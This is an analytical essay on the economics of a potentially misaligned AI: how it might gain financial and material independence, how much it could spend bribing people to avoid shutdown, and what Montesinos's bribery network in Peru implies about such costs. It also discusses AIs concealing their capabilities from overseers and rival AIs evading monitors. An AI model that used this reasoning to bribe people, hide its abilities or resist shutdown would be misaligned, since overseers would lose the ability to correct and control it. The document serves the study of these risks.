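Financial independence would protect the AI from individual refusals, but it would still depend on people collectively. An AI with a trillion dollars would stop running if nobody would sell it electricity, and offering a higher price would not help if every seller was determined or legally obliged to refuse. Such a collective refusal would be much harder to organise, though, because persuading one bank would no longer be enough.

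An AI is materially independent if it can power, repair and replace its hardware without human labour. An AI that owned a data centre and a warehouse full of spare chips and solar panels could survive a boycott for some time, but it would be materially independent only if it could make replacements before they wore out.

After material independence, when an AI's machines could produce all the goods it needed, it might not need an income at all. People earn money mainly to buy what others produce, and the AI would have much less reason to buy. It would still need land and minerals, which people own. The owners could charge for them or refuse to sell, but a refusal would work only if they could keep the AI's machines out.

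The AI might therefore have the most money while it was still vulnerable. Its income would reflect how much people were willing to pay it, and they could stop paying. If its income later fell to nothing, that could mean either that people had cut it off or that it no longer needed them.

### Estimates of when AI could do without human labour

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, forecasts when AI systems could meet a slightly more demanding condition, which is that they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to run the power stations, maintain the buildings and eventually mine quartz, make chips and find new materials when the old ones ran short. In January 2026, she thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

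Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra assumes companies throughout the AI industry will automate their own work as soon as they can, because automation will be faster and cheaper. She expects regulation and other obstacles to delay this by at most a couple of years once the technology is ready. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar jobs, so that a robot could read the manual, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

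Planned Obsolescence describes a possible order of events. Within a couple of years, AI systems could continue AI research by themselves, even if only slowly. A couple of years later they could contribute more to it than people do, and within another year people's involvement would only hinder it. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating chip factories and power stations would then mainly require building enough robots and having AI systems control them.

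Lee's doubts come largely from his reporting on robots. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where small wheeled robots delivered lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked, and their maker is now far bigger, but they are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human help and low profits slowed their spread. Self-driving cars handled 99 per cent of situations correctly long before they were reliable enough to do without a driver.

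One of the main disagreements is whether humanoid robots are limited more by their software or their hardware. Cotra thinks software is probably the greater problem. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks today's robot hands fall well short of human ones and robots break down too often. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest.

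Repairs matter because the number of robots at work depends on how long each one lasts, as well as on how many are made. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, in ten years they would be making about 10 million a year. If each robot lasted a year, about 10 million would be working at any time. If each lasted a week before it needed replacing, the same production would keep fewer than 200,000 working, far below the tens of millions of workers in Cotra's guess.

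People might also keep doing the physical work for some time under an AI's direction. Lee thinks an AI could use cameras and earpieces to run a whole society of willing people a decade or more before robots could replace them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully autonomous factories, because directing people needs only better software. Such a society would be extremely productive, but its workers could still refuse instructions. Lee doubts that people would put up with this arrangement and hopes they wouldn't.

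Material independence could come sooner than a forecast based on today's factories would suggest, for two reasons. First, robots could help build more robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looks at which components would run out first but mostly leaves this effect aside, although Epoch AI expects it to become crucial later. Second, Cotra thinks a very advanced AI might develop tiny, partly biological machines that could reproduce themselves without most of today's industry. Lee accepts that clever enough systems would probably find some such method, but thinks it might take decades.

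Nobody has the numbers that would settle the argument. Cotra would like a map of the whole process of making and running AI, with a count of the people and machines at each stage, but no one seems to have made one. Her ten-year estimate is therefore a judgement about a very long chain of jobs, and a single job that robots could not do would keep AI dependent on people. Lee's comparisons are also weak, because delivering lunches was never very profitable, whereas companies would pay a great deal for more AI chips. He replies that replacing a chip factory's staff might save wages without producing many more chips, because experienced workers' knowledge may be what is scarce.

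### An economy that no longer sells to people

*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a chapter by Korinek and Lockwood for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, considers what a government could do if AI came to own most of the economy. It describes two stages without predicting when either will arrive. In the first, machines do most of the work, but people still own them and consume what they produce, so an AI selling services would still depend on human customers. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output for their own purposes, such as building more infrastructure, and people never consume that share.

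The chapter models the second stage with a single AI that owns all the capital. The AI spends a fixed share of its output on its own goals, and the government taxes the rest and gives the money to people. In the simplest version, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is people's discount factor, so if β is 0.96, the rate is 4 per cent.

Suppose the AI starts the year with capital worth 100, and production increases this to 125. If it spends 4 per cent of the 125 on its own goals, it has 120 left. A 4 per cent tax gives people 4.8, and the AI reinvests the remaining 115.2. A higher tax would give people more now but slow the growth of what they could tax later. If preferences about when to consume are less flexible and growth before tax is the same, Korinek and Lockwood's best tax rate rises to about 11 per cent. People would then receive about 13 in the first year, and the AI's capital would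 grow to only 107.

In this economy the people would be the ones living on rent, because they would receive money from production that required none of their work, as citizens of Kuwait do from oil. But a misaligned AI, unlike an oil field, might resist being taxed. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government can collect the tax, and they also apply their model to an AI that a government or charity runs for people's benefit. If a misaligned AI had reached material independence, people could not make it pay by refusing to work for it or trade with it. They would need some way to seize or disable its machines.

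## How much an AI would have left for bribes

An AI can bribe people only with what remains after its other spending:

bribe budget = income − running costs − investment

If an AI earns 100 million dollars a year and its running costs are 60 million, it has 40 million to divide between bribes and investment, which is spending that raises later income, such as buying more processors.

### Growth or bribes

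If the AI could double its money every year, the 40 million would become 1.28 billion in five years, so a bribe that bought only goodwill would be very expensive. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the 40 million would grow to only 51 million, and the AI would give up much less by spending it now. An AI with very profitable investments would therefore pay few bribes early on, unless its survival depended on them.

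Survival is different because investments are worthless to an AI that no longer runs. Suppose it has 100 million dollars, doubles its money every year and wants as much as possible after five years. There is a 10 per cent chance that the owner of its computers will shut it down this year, and a bribe would reduce that to 5 per cent. Without the bribe, it has a 90 per cent chance of 3.2 billion, which is worth 2.88 billion on average. If it pays 5.3 million, it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping what the other 94.7 million grows into, which is worth about the same. So it should pay at most 5.3 million. The rate of growth doesn't affect this limit, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. The largest share of its wealth worth paying is

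1 − (chance of survival without the bribe ÷ chance of survival with it)

The AI would pay up to 47 per cent of its wealth for a bribe that raised its chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent. If it were certain to be shut down without the bribe, it would pay everything, as the threatened ruler does in Acemoglu and colleagues' model.

An early AI might avoid paying anyone by staying unnoticed, since people who don't know it exists won't ask for money, and offering them a bribe would reveal it. An AI that has never tried to bribe anyone may therefore not have needed to yet. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models an AI whose overseers would halt it if they knew how capable it was. Suppose it would gain $100 million by continuing to run, and tests would expose any deception one time in five. Hiding its ability is then worth up to $80 million. In the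 model, if hiding costs less than that and very capable systems are not too common, all the very capable systems hide, including those that mean no harm.

### What people would gain by removing it

A kleptocrat's protection depends partly on whether his income ends with him (F) or passes to his successors (Z). An AI's earnings could do either. If people delete an AI that sells bookkeeping, its earnings stop, but if they can capture it and make it work safely for them, they receive those earnings.

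| Source | If people destroy the AI | If they capture it and can run it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance work, services and trading | Income ends (F) | Income passes to the captors (Z) |
| Continuing theft | Income ends (F) | Income ends, unless the captors are willing to steal |
| Data centres the AI owns | Captors get them (Z) | Captors get them (Z) |
| Stolen money it still holds | A single prize for whoever can seize it | The same |

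The distinction is less clear in practice. If the bookkeeping AI were gone, its customers would still need a bookkeeper. Some of the money they had paid the AI would go to its competitors, who might therefore be keen to help remove it.

Whoever helps to remove the AI may also get nothing from its assets. The American government, for example, asked a court to let it keep the Prince Group bitcoins. If the owner of a data centre reported an AI, all the AI's money might go to the state or to the victims of its thefts. Governments can change that by rewarding informants. The American securities regulator pays them between 10 and 30 per cent of what it collects in large cases. If an AI held a billion dollars and an informant could expect 10 per cent of it, the AI would have to pay him more than $100 million to keep him quiet.

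### The price of one group's consent

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the ruler taxes the people he may have to bribe. An AI might tax nobody and still make people worse off, by taking their jobs or driving up their electricity bills. The model does not cover this case. The formulas and figures that follow come from a small extension that does, and are not their results.

Let h be what the AI's presence costs the pivotal group in each period. If the group leaves the AI alone, it bears that cost now and in every later period, for a discounted total of h/(1 − β), where β is the group's discount factor. A single payment has to be at least that large, which is 2.5h if β is 0.6 and 10h if β is 0.9. For example, if an AI's data centre raises a town's electricity bills by 10 million dollars a year, the town would want at least 25 million dollars to leave it alone at the lower β and 100 million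 at the higher.

The town may also hope to inherit something. As in the original model, the AI can offer it all of one period's income, F + Z. If the town instead joins a successful challenge, it gets half of Z in every period and no longer bears the cost h. It accepts the bribe if

F + Z − h/(1 − β) ≥ (Z/2)/(1 − β)

which means that the F the AI needs is

F ≥ h/(1 − β) + Z(β − ½)/(1 − β)

Both kinds of income are counted after running costs. Suppose the AI has 100 million a year and β is 0.9. If the town and its allies could only destroy the AI, all of this income is F, which is just enough to satisfy the town. If they could capture the AI and run it safely, all of it is Z, and the AI would need 500 million of F but have none. Better ways to control a captured AI would therefore make it harder for an AI to buy protection, at least from people patient enough to have a β above ½.

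If the AI has saved 100 million in stolen money, the town can have all of it by staying loyal or half of it by joining the challenge. The savings therefore give the town a 50 million incentive to stay loyal, whatever β is. But the AI can pay out its savings only once, and would then need other money to meet the next challenge. Savings may therefore protect it only for a while, whereas a yearly income could deter a challenge every year.

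The AI could also reduce the bribe it needs to pay by doing less harm. If β is 0.9, each million dollars it takes off the town's annual bills lowers the bribe by 10 million. A kleptocrat can do the same by cutting taxes, and an AI short of cash might well prefer this option.

The AI would also need less money up front if the town believed it would keep paying. The table shows the size of each payment if the first is certain and each later one depends on the AI keeping its word. It assumes that once the AI misses a payment, it never pays again, and that by then the town can no longer remove it.

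| Chance that each later payment arrives, if the previous one did | β = 0.6 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5h | 10h |
| 50% | 1.75h | 5.5h |
| 80% | 1.3h | 2.8h |
| 100% | h | h |

An AI that people trusted completely would only have to cover the harm it did each period.

The bribe people would want for leaving the AI alone rises steeply if they think it may kill them. Suppose life without the AI is worth u to a group in each period, and leaving the AI alone means a 10 per cent chance of death before each later period. If the discount factor β is 0.9, the group's whole future is worth 5.3u instead of 10u, so it would want a payment worth 4.7 periods of life. Very impatient people would want much less, because they care little about the years they might lose. If β is 0.6, the payment is only 0.33u.

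If the risk of death is high enough, no sum of money is worth taking it. If someone's life is worth 5 to him now and no amount of money could make it worth more than 6, he should refuse any offer that carries a risk of death above one in six. Similarly, *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which explosive growth from AI is worth a risk of extinction only if extra income keeps adding substantially to people's well-being, or if they expect to live much longer. An AI that could offer longer lives might therefore win over people it could not bribe with money.

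### What bribes cost in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's secret police under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s and bribed much of the state on his behalf. He kept receipts, made some recipients sign contracts and had the negotiations filmed, which left an unusually good record of the prices. McMillan and Zoido used this record in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori a third term.

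| Recipients | Usual payment a month | Total a month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| Large television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess because the records are incomplete. Altogether, he paid roughly $3.5 million a month, or $42 million a year.

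His official bribe budget was much smaller. By 2000 his agency received about 1.5 million dollars a month. Salaries and operations took about a quarter of that, which left 1.1 million for him to spend without accounting for it. The interior ministry and the armed forces secretly gave him another 750,000. The two sums would have bought the judges and the politicians but not the television channels, so he also took money from state contracts and from partners in arms deals. According to his bookkeeper, 8 to 9 million a month was coming in by then.

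McMillan and Zoido argue that television cost so much mainly because Montesinos needed every widely watched channel. Any one he left unbribed could have told the whole country what he was doing. Politicians were easier to replace. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority, and Montesinos bribed 12 opposition members to join it, two more than he needed, so that no single defector could threaten the majority. In the Supreme Court he needed only three of five judges. More politicians and judges were willing to take bribes than he needed, so he could get each of them fairly cheaply.

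The channels were also worth more to him. Peruvians could have forced the government out by protesting together, but each needed to know that others would protest too. A television broadcast could show everyone an abuse at once, and viewers would know that everyone else had seen it.

Montesinos usually paid in monthly instalments. No court would have enforced his contracts, and anyone paid in full in advance would have had little reason to stay loyal. Instalments gave both sides something to lose, as did each side's ability to denounce the other. He also paid more than he had to. When one congressman rejected 5,000 dollars a month and asked for 20,000, Montesinos agreed. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he left people some profit so that they would want to keep dealing with him.

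The arrangement still failed. Montesinos had not bribed Channel N, a small cable channel owned by the same family as the newspaper *El Comercio*. He may have thought that the family would refuse, since it was financially secure and proud of its reputation, or that a channel with a few tens of thousands of subscribers did not matter. In September 2000 his bookkeeper took a tape of him paying a congressman 15,000 dollars, and two opposition politicians obtained it. Channel N showed it repeatedly, the bribed channels eventually showed it too, and the government collapsed. Such a tape does not always bring down a leader, and President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine survived similar recordings the same year. Fujimori, however, was already in trouble because of a weak economy and a blatantly rigged election.

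Some of the incomes discussed earlier would have easily covered these prices. The 42 million dollars a year that Montesinos spent on bribes is worth about 80 million today, and North Korea's record cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 brought in 25 times that. But the 11,182 dollars that Opus 5 made in a simulated year of vending would have bribed a Peruvian Supreme Court judge for a month or two. Bribes would cost more in a larger and richer country. Montesinos's came to about 0.08 per cent of Peru's GDP, and the same share of American GDP would be about 25 billion dollars a year.

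An AI would probably need even more than these figures suggest, because Montesinos could offer people many favors that cost him nothing. He controlled military promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 top posts. He could fix a lawsuit or direct government advertising to a friendly channel. He could also punish people. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had refused a $19 million bribe. Six months later the government took away his citizenship, and with it his right to own the channel. An AI without a state behind it would have to pay cash for most of this or do without it.

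An AI would also need considerable skill to run a bribery network. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people, and he tapped the phones of friends and enemies to check that they kept their bargains. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), AI agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth and an ability to model adversaries. An AI could therefore afford such a network before it could run one, although METR's finding may not hold for long because models are improving so fast.

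### Before and after financial independence

Until an AI is financially independent, any single firm that could cut off its income has the kind of bargaining power that each Peruvian television channel had over the government that bribed it. Suppose an AI has 30 million dollars a year after running costs, and five such firms discover what it is. If the AI and the five firms split the money equally, the AI keeps only 5 million. It could therefore afford few bribes at the stage when it badly needed them.

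Once an AI can replace any of these firms, each can charge less for its cooperation. Mohseni proves an extreme version of this, in which the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups. The groups undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without an agreement, however much the AI depends on what they sell. Suppliers can avoid this by bargaining together, and one with no close substitute can still charge a great deal.

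So financial independence lets an AI keep more of its income and makes most individuals cheaper to buy. It is still vulnerable to a joint refusal, which it can counter with divide-and-rule. If a boycott would fail without one large country, the AI needs to satisfy only that country. But the harm to a country can be much greater than the harm to a town. If the AI cost the country 10 billion dollars a year, the single payment at a β of 0.9 would be 100 billion dollars. Bribing enough of the country's legislators would cost far less, as Montesinos found.

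If there were several such AIs, each might leave the bribes to the others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that an AI may rely on human resources and still gain no advantage over its rivals by making people better off. If a grateful public tolerates all AIs equally, the one that pays spends money that its rivals can invest. Paying would give an AI an advantage only if people rewarded it more than the AIs that didn't pay.

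Mohseni models the same problem with AIs that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. If some leave 5 per cent to people and others leave nothing, the selfish ones spread unless their average penalty is more than 5 per cent of what they have. With a fine of 20 per cent, the average penalty is 10 per cent if monitors catch them half the time, which is enough to stop them spreading. If monitors catch them only one time in six, the average falls to about 3 per cent and the selfish ones take over.

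People may also see material independence coming, and if they expected worse treatment afterwards, they would have good reason to stop the AI while they still could. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, people may halt an AI's progress even though both sides would have been better off continuing on agreed terms, because the AI cannot credibly promise how it will behave once it is stronger. By then, it might be able to outwit whoever was supposed to enforce the promise. Mohseni concludes that any binding commitment should come early, while people can still refuse to go on.

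If people expect an AI to stop paying them when it no longer needs them, they will want more of the money now. When the chance that each later payment arrives falls from 100 to 80 per cent, the payment they require rises from h to 2.8h at a β of 0.9. They may also expect to suffer more later, which makes h larger. So the AI might have to offer its largest bribes shortly before material independence, when it would also have the most money.

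### After material independence

Mohseni gives the best argument that payments would then stop. His model divides one unit of resources between people and an AI that does not care about them. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. If people's share is large enough to keep them working for the AI, its output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability. If it takes everything and does without them, its output is θκ, where θ measures its independence and runs from 0 to 1. It prefers to cooperate with people only if

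κ(1 − x) ≥ θκ, which means x ≤ 1 − θ

An AI that could produce 90 per cent of its full output without people (θ = 0.9) would leave them at most 10 per cent of resources, and one that could produce 99 per cent would leave them at most 1 per cent. This limit does not depend on the AI's capability, so a richer AI would not leave people a larger share. If people could also do damage equal to a fraction γ of the AI's full output, the limit would rise to 1 − θ + γ. But γ shrinks as the AI's output grows, unless people's ability to do damage grows with it. Damage of 1 trillion dollars is 10 per cent of an output of 10 trillion but only 0.1 per cent of 1,000 trillion.

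People might still live comfortably on a small share of resources. If technology made resources 20 times as productive in human hands, people in this model would need only 5 per cent of them to live as well as they did before AI. The AI could accept leaving them that share until it reached 95 per cent independence, though it would leave them less if it had enough bargaining power.

The best argument for large payments is that an AI could easily afford them once it was rich enough. Suppose an AI owned 100 times as much as all of humanity owns today, and a payment would raise its chance of surviving human attacks from 98 to 99 per cent. By the formula for survival, that increase would be worth about 1 per cent of the AI's wealth, or as much as humanity now owns. People could receive this much without working for the AI, as long as they remained slightly dangerous to it.

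In reply to a similar argument, Mohseni says that being able to afford something is not a reason to buy it. Americans could easily have afforded to keep their horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, but most of the animals disappeared. This is convincing if people are as harmless to the AI as the horses were to farmers. If people can still do damage, the AI has to compare the cost of bribing them with the cost of guarding its machines or disarming its opponents. Robots that made everything else cheap would probably make guarding cheap too, so the AI might pay bribes for a while and then stop.

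How much an AI could spare also depends on its goals. An AI with a limited goal, such as keeping one factory running forever, would lose little by being generous once it had what it needed. Mohseni's strongest conclusions assume that the AI can always use more resources. He also accepts that an AI might leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without touching what they have, in which case they would receive no bribe but might not need one.

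Thompson is more hopeful about an AI that wants more of everything, as long as people can still make something it wants. He assumes the AI is too strong for anyone to punish, but people can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist, so it may pay for them in advance. Suppose the goods are worth 100 to the AI when they arrive, after the cost of buying them, and it could get 80 now by ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere. It will pay in advance if its own discount factor is at least 0.8. If the AI can take what people make year after year, it may also prefer a moderate tax to outright theft, for the reason Olson gave for his stationary bandit.

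He expects such an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but a long life does not make an investor patient if it has better uses for its money. An AI that can double its resources every year would lose by giving up 60 now for 100 next year, because the 60 would have grown to 120. Its discount factor is in effect 0.5, so it would refuse to pay in advance for the goods in the example. It would become more patient as growth slowed, but by then its machines might be able to make the goods themselves. If it could get 99 without people instead of 80, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.99 to pay in advance.

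### Loyalty when machines make the goods

A materially independent AI could still pay people with what its machines produced. Whether this bought their loyalty would depend largely on who else had such machines.

If the AI owned nearly all of them, people might depend on it for food and electricity. It could win support very cheaply, because anyone who lost its favour would have no other way to get them. Iraq's government had a weaker form of this power when it handed out monthly rations under sanctions. An AI could have more, because it would not need the recipients to grow the food.

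If people owned productive machines themselves, they would be harder to bribe. Suppose each doubling of income improves someone's life by the same amount. A person living on 50,000 dollars a year would then gain as much from an extra 50,000 as a person living on 5 million would from another 5 million. Peru offers some evidence that financial security makes people harder to bribe. The television owners who sold their news programmes were heavily in debt, and McMillan and Zoido think they might have been even harder to bribe if their finances had been sounder.

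Some things would stay scarce however much the machines produced, such as land in a particular place or a seat on a supreme court. Montesinos used such favours constantly, once offering a judge the presidency of the national elections board as well as an extra $10,000 a month. An AI could buy land from willing owners, but it could hand out public offices only if it already controlled the people who make the appointments.
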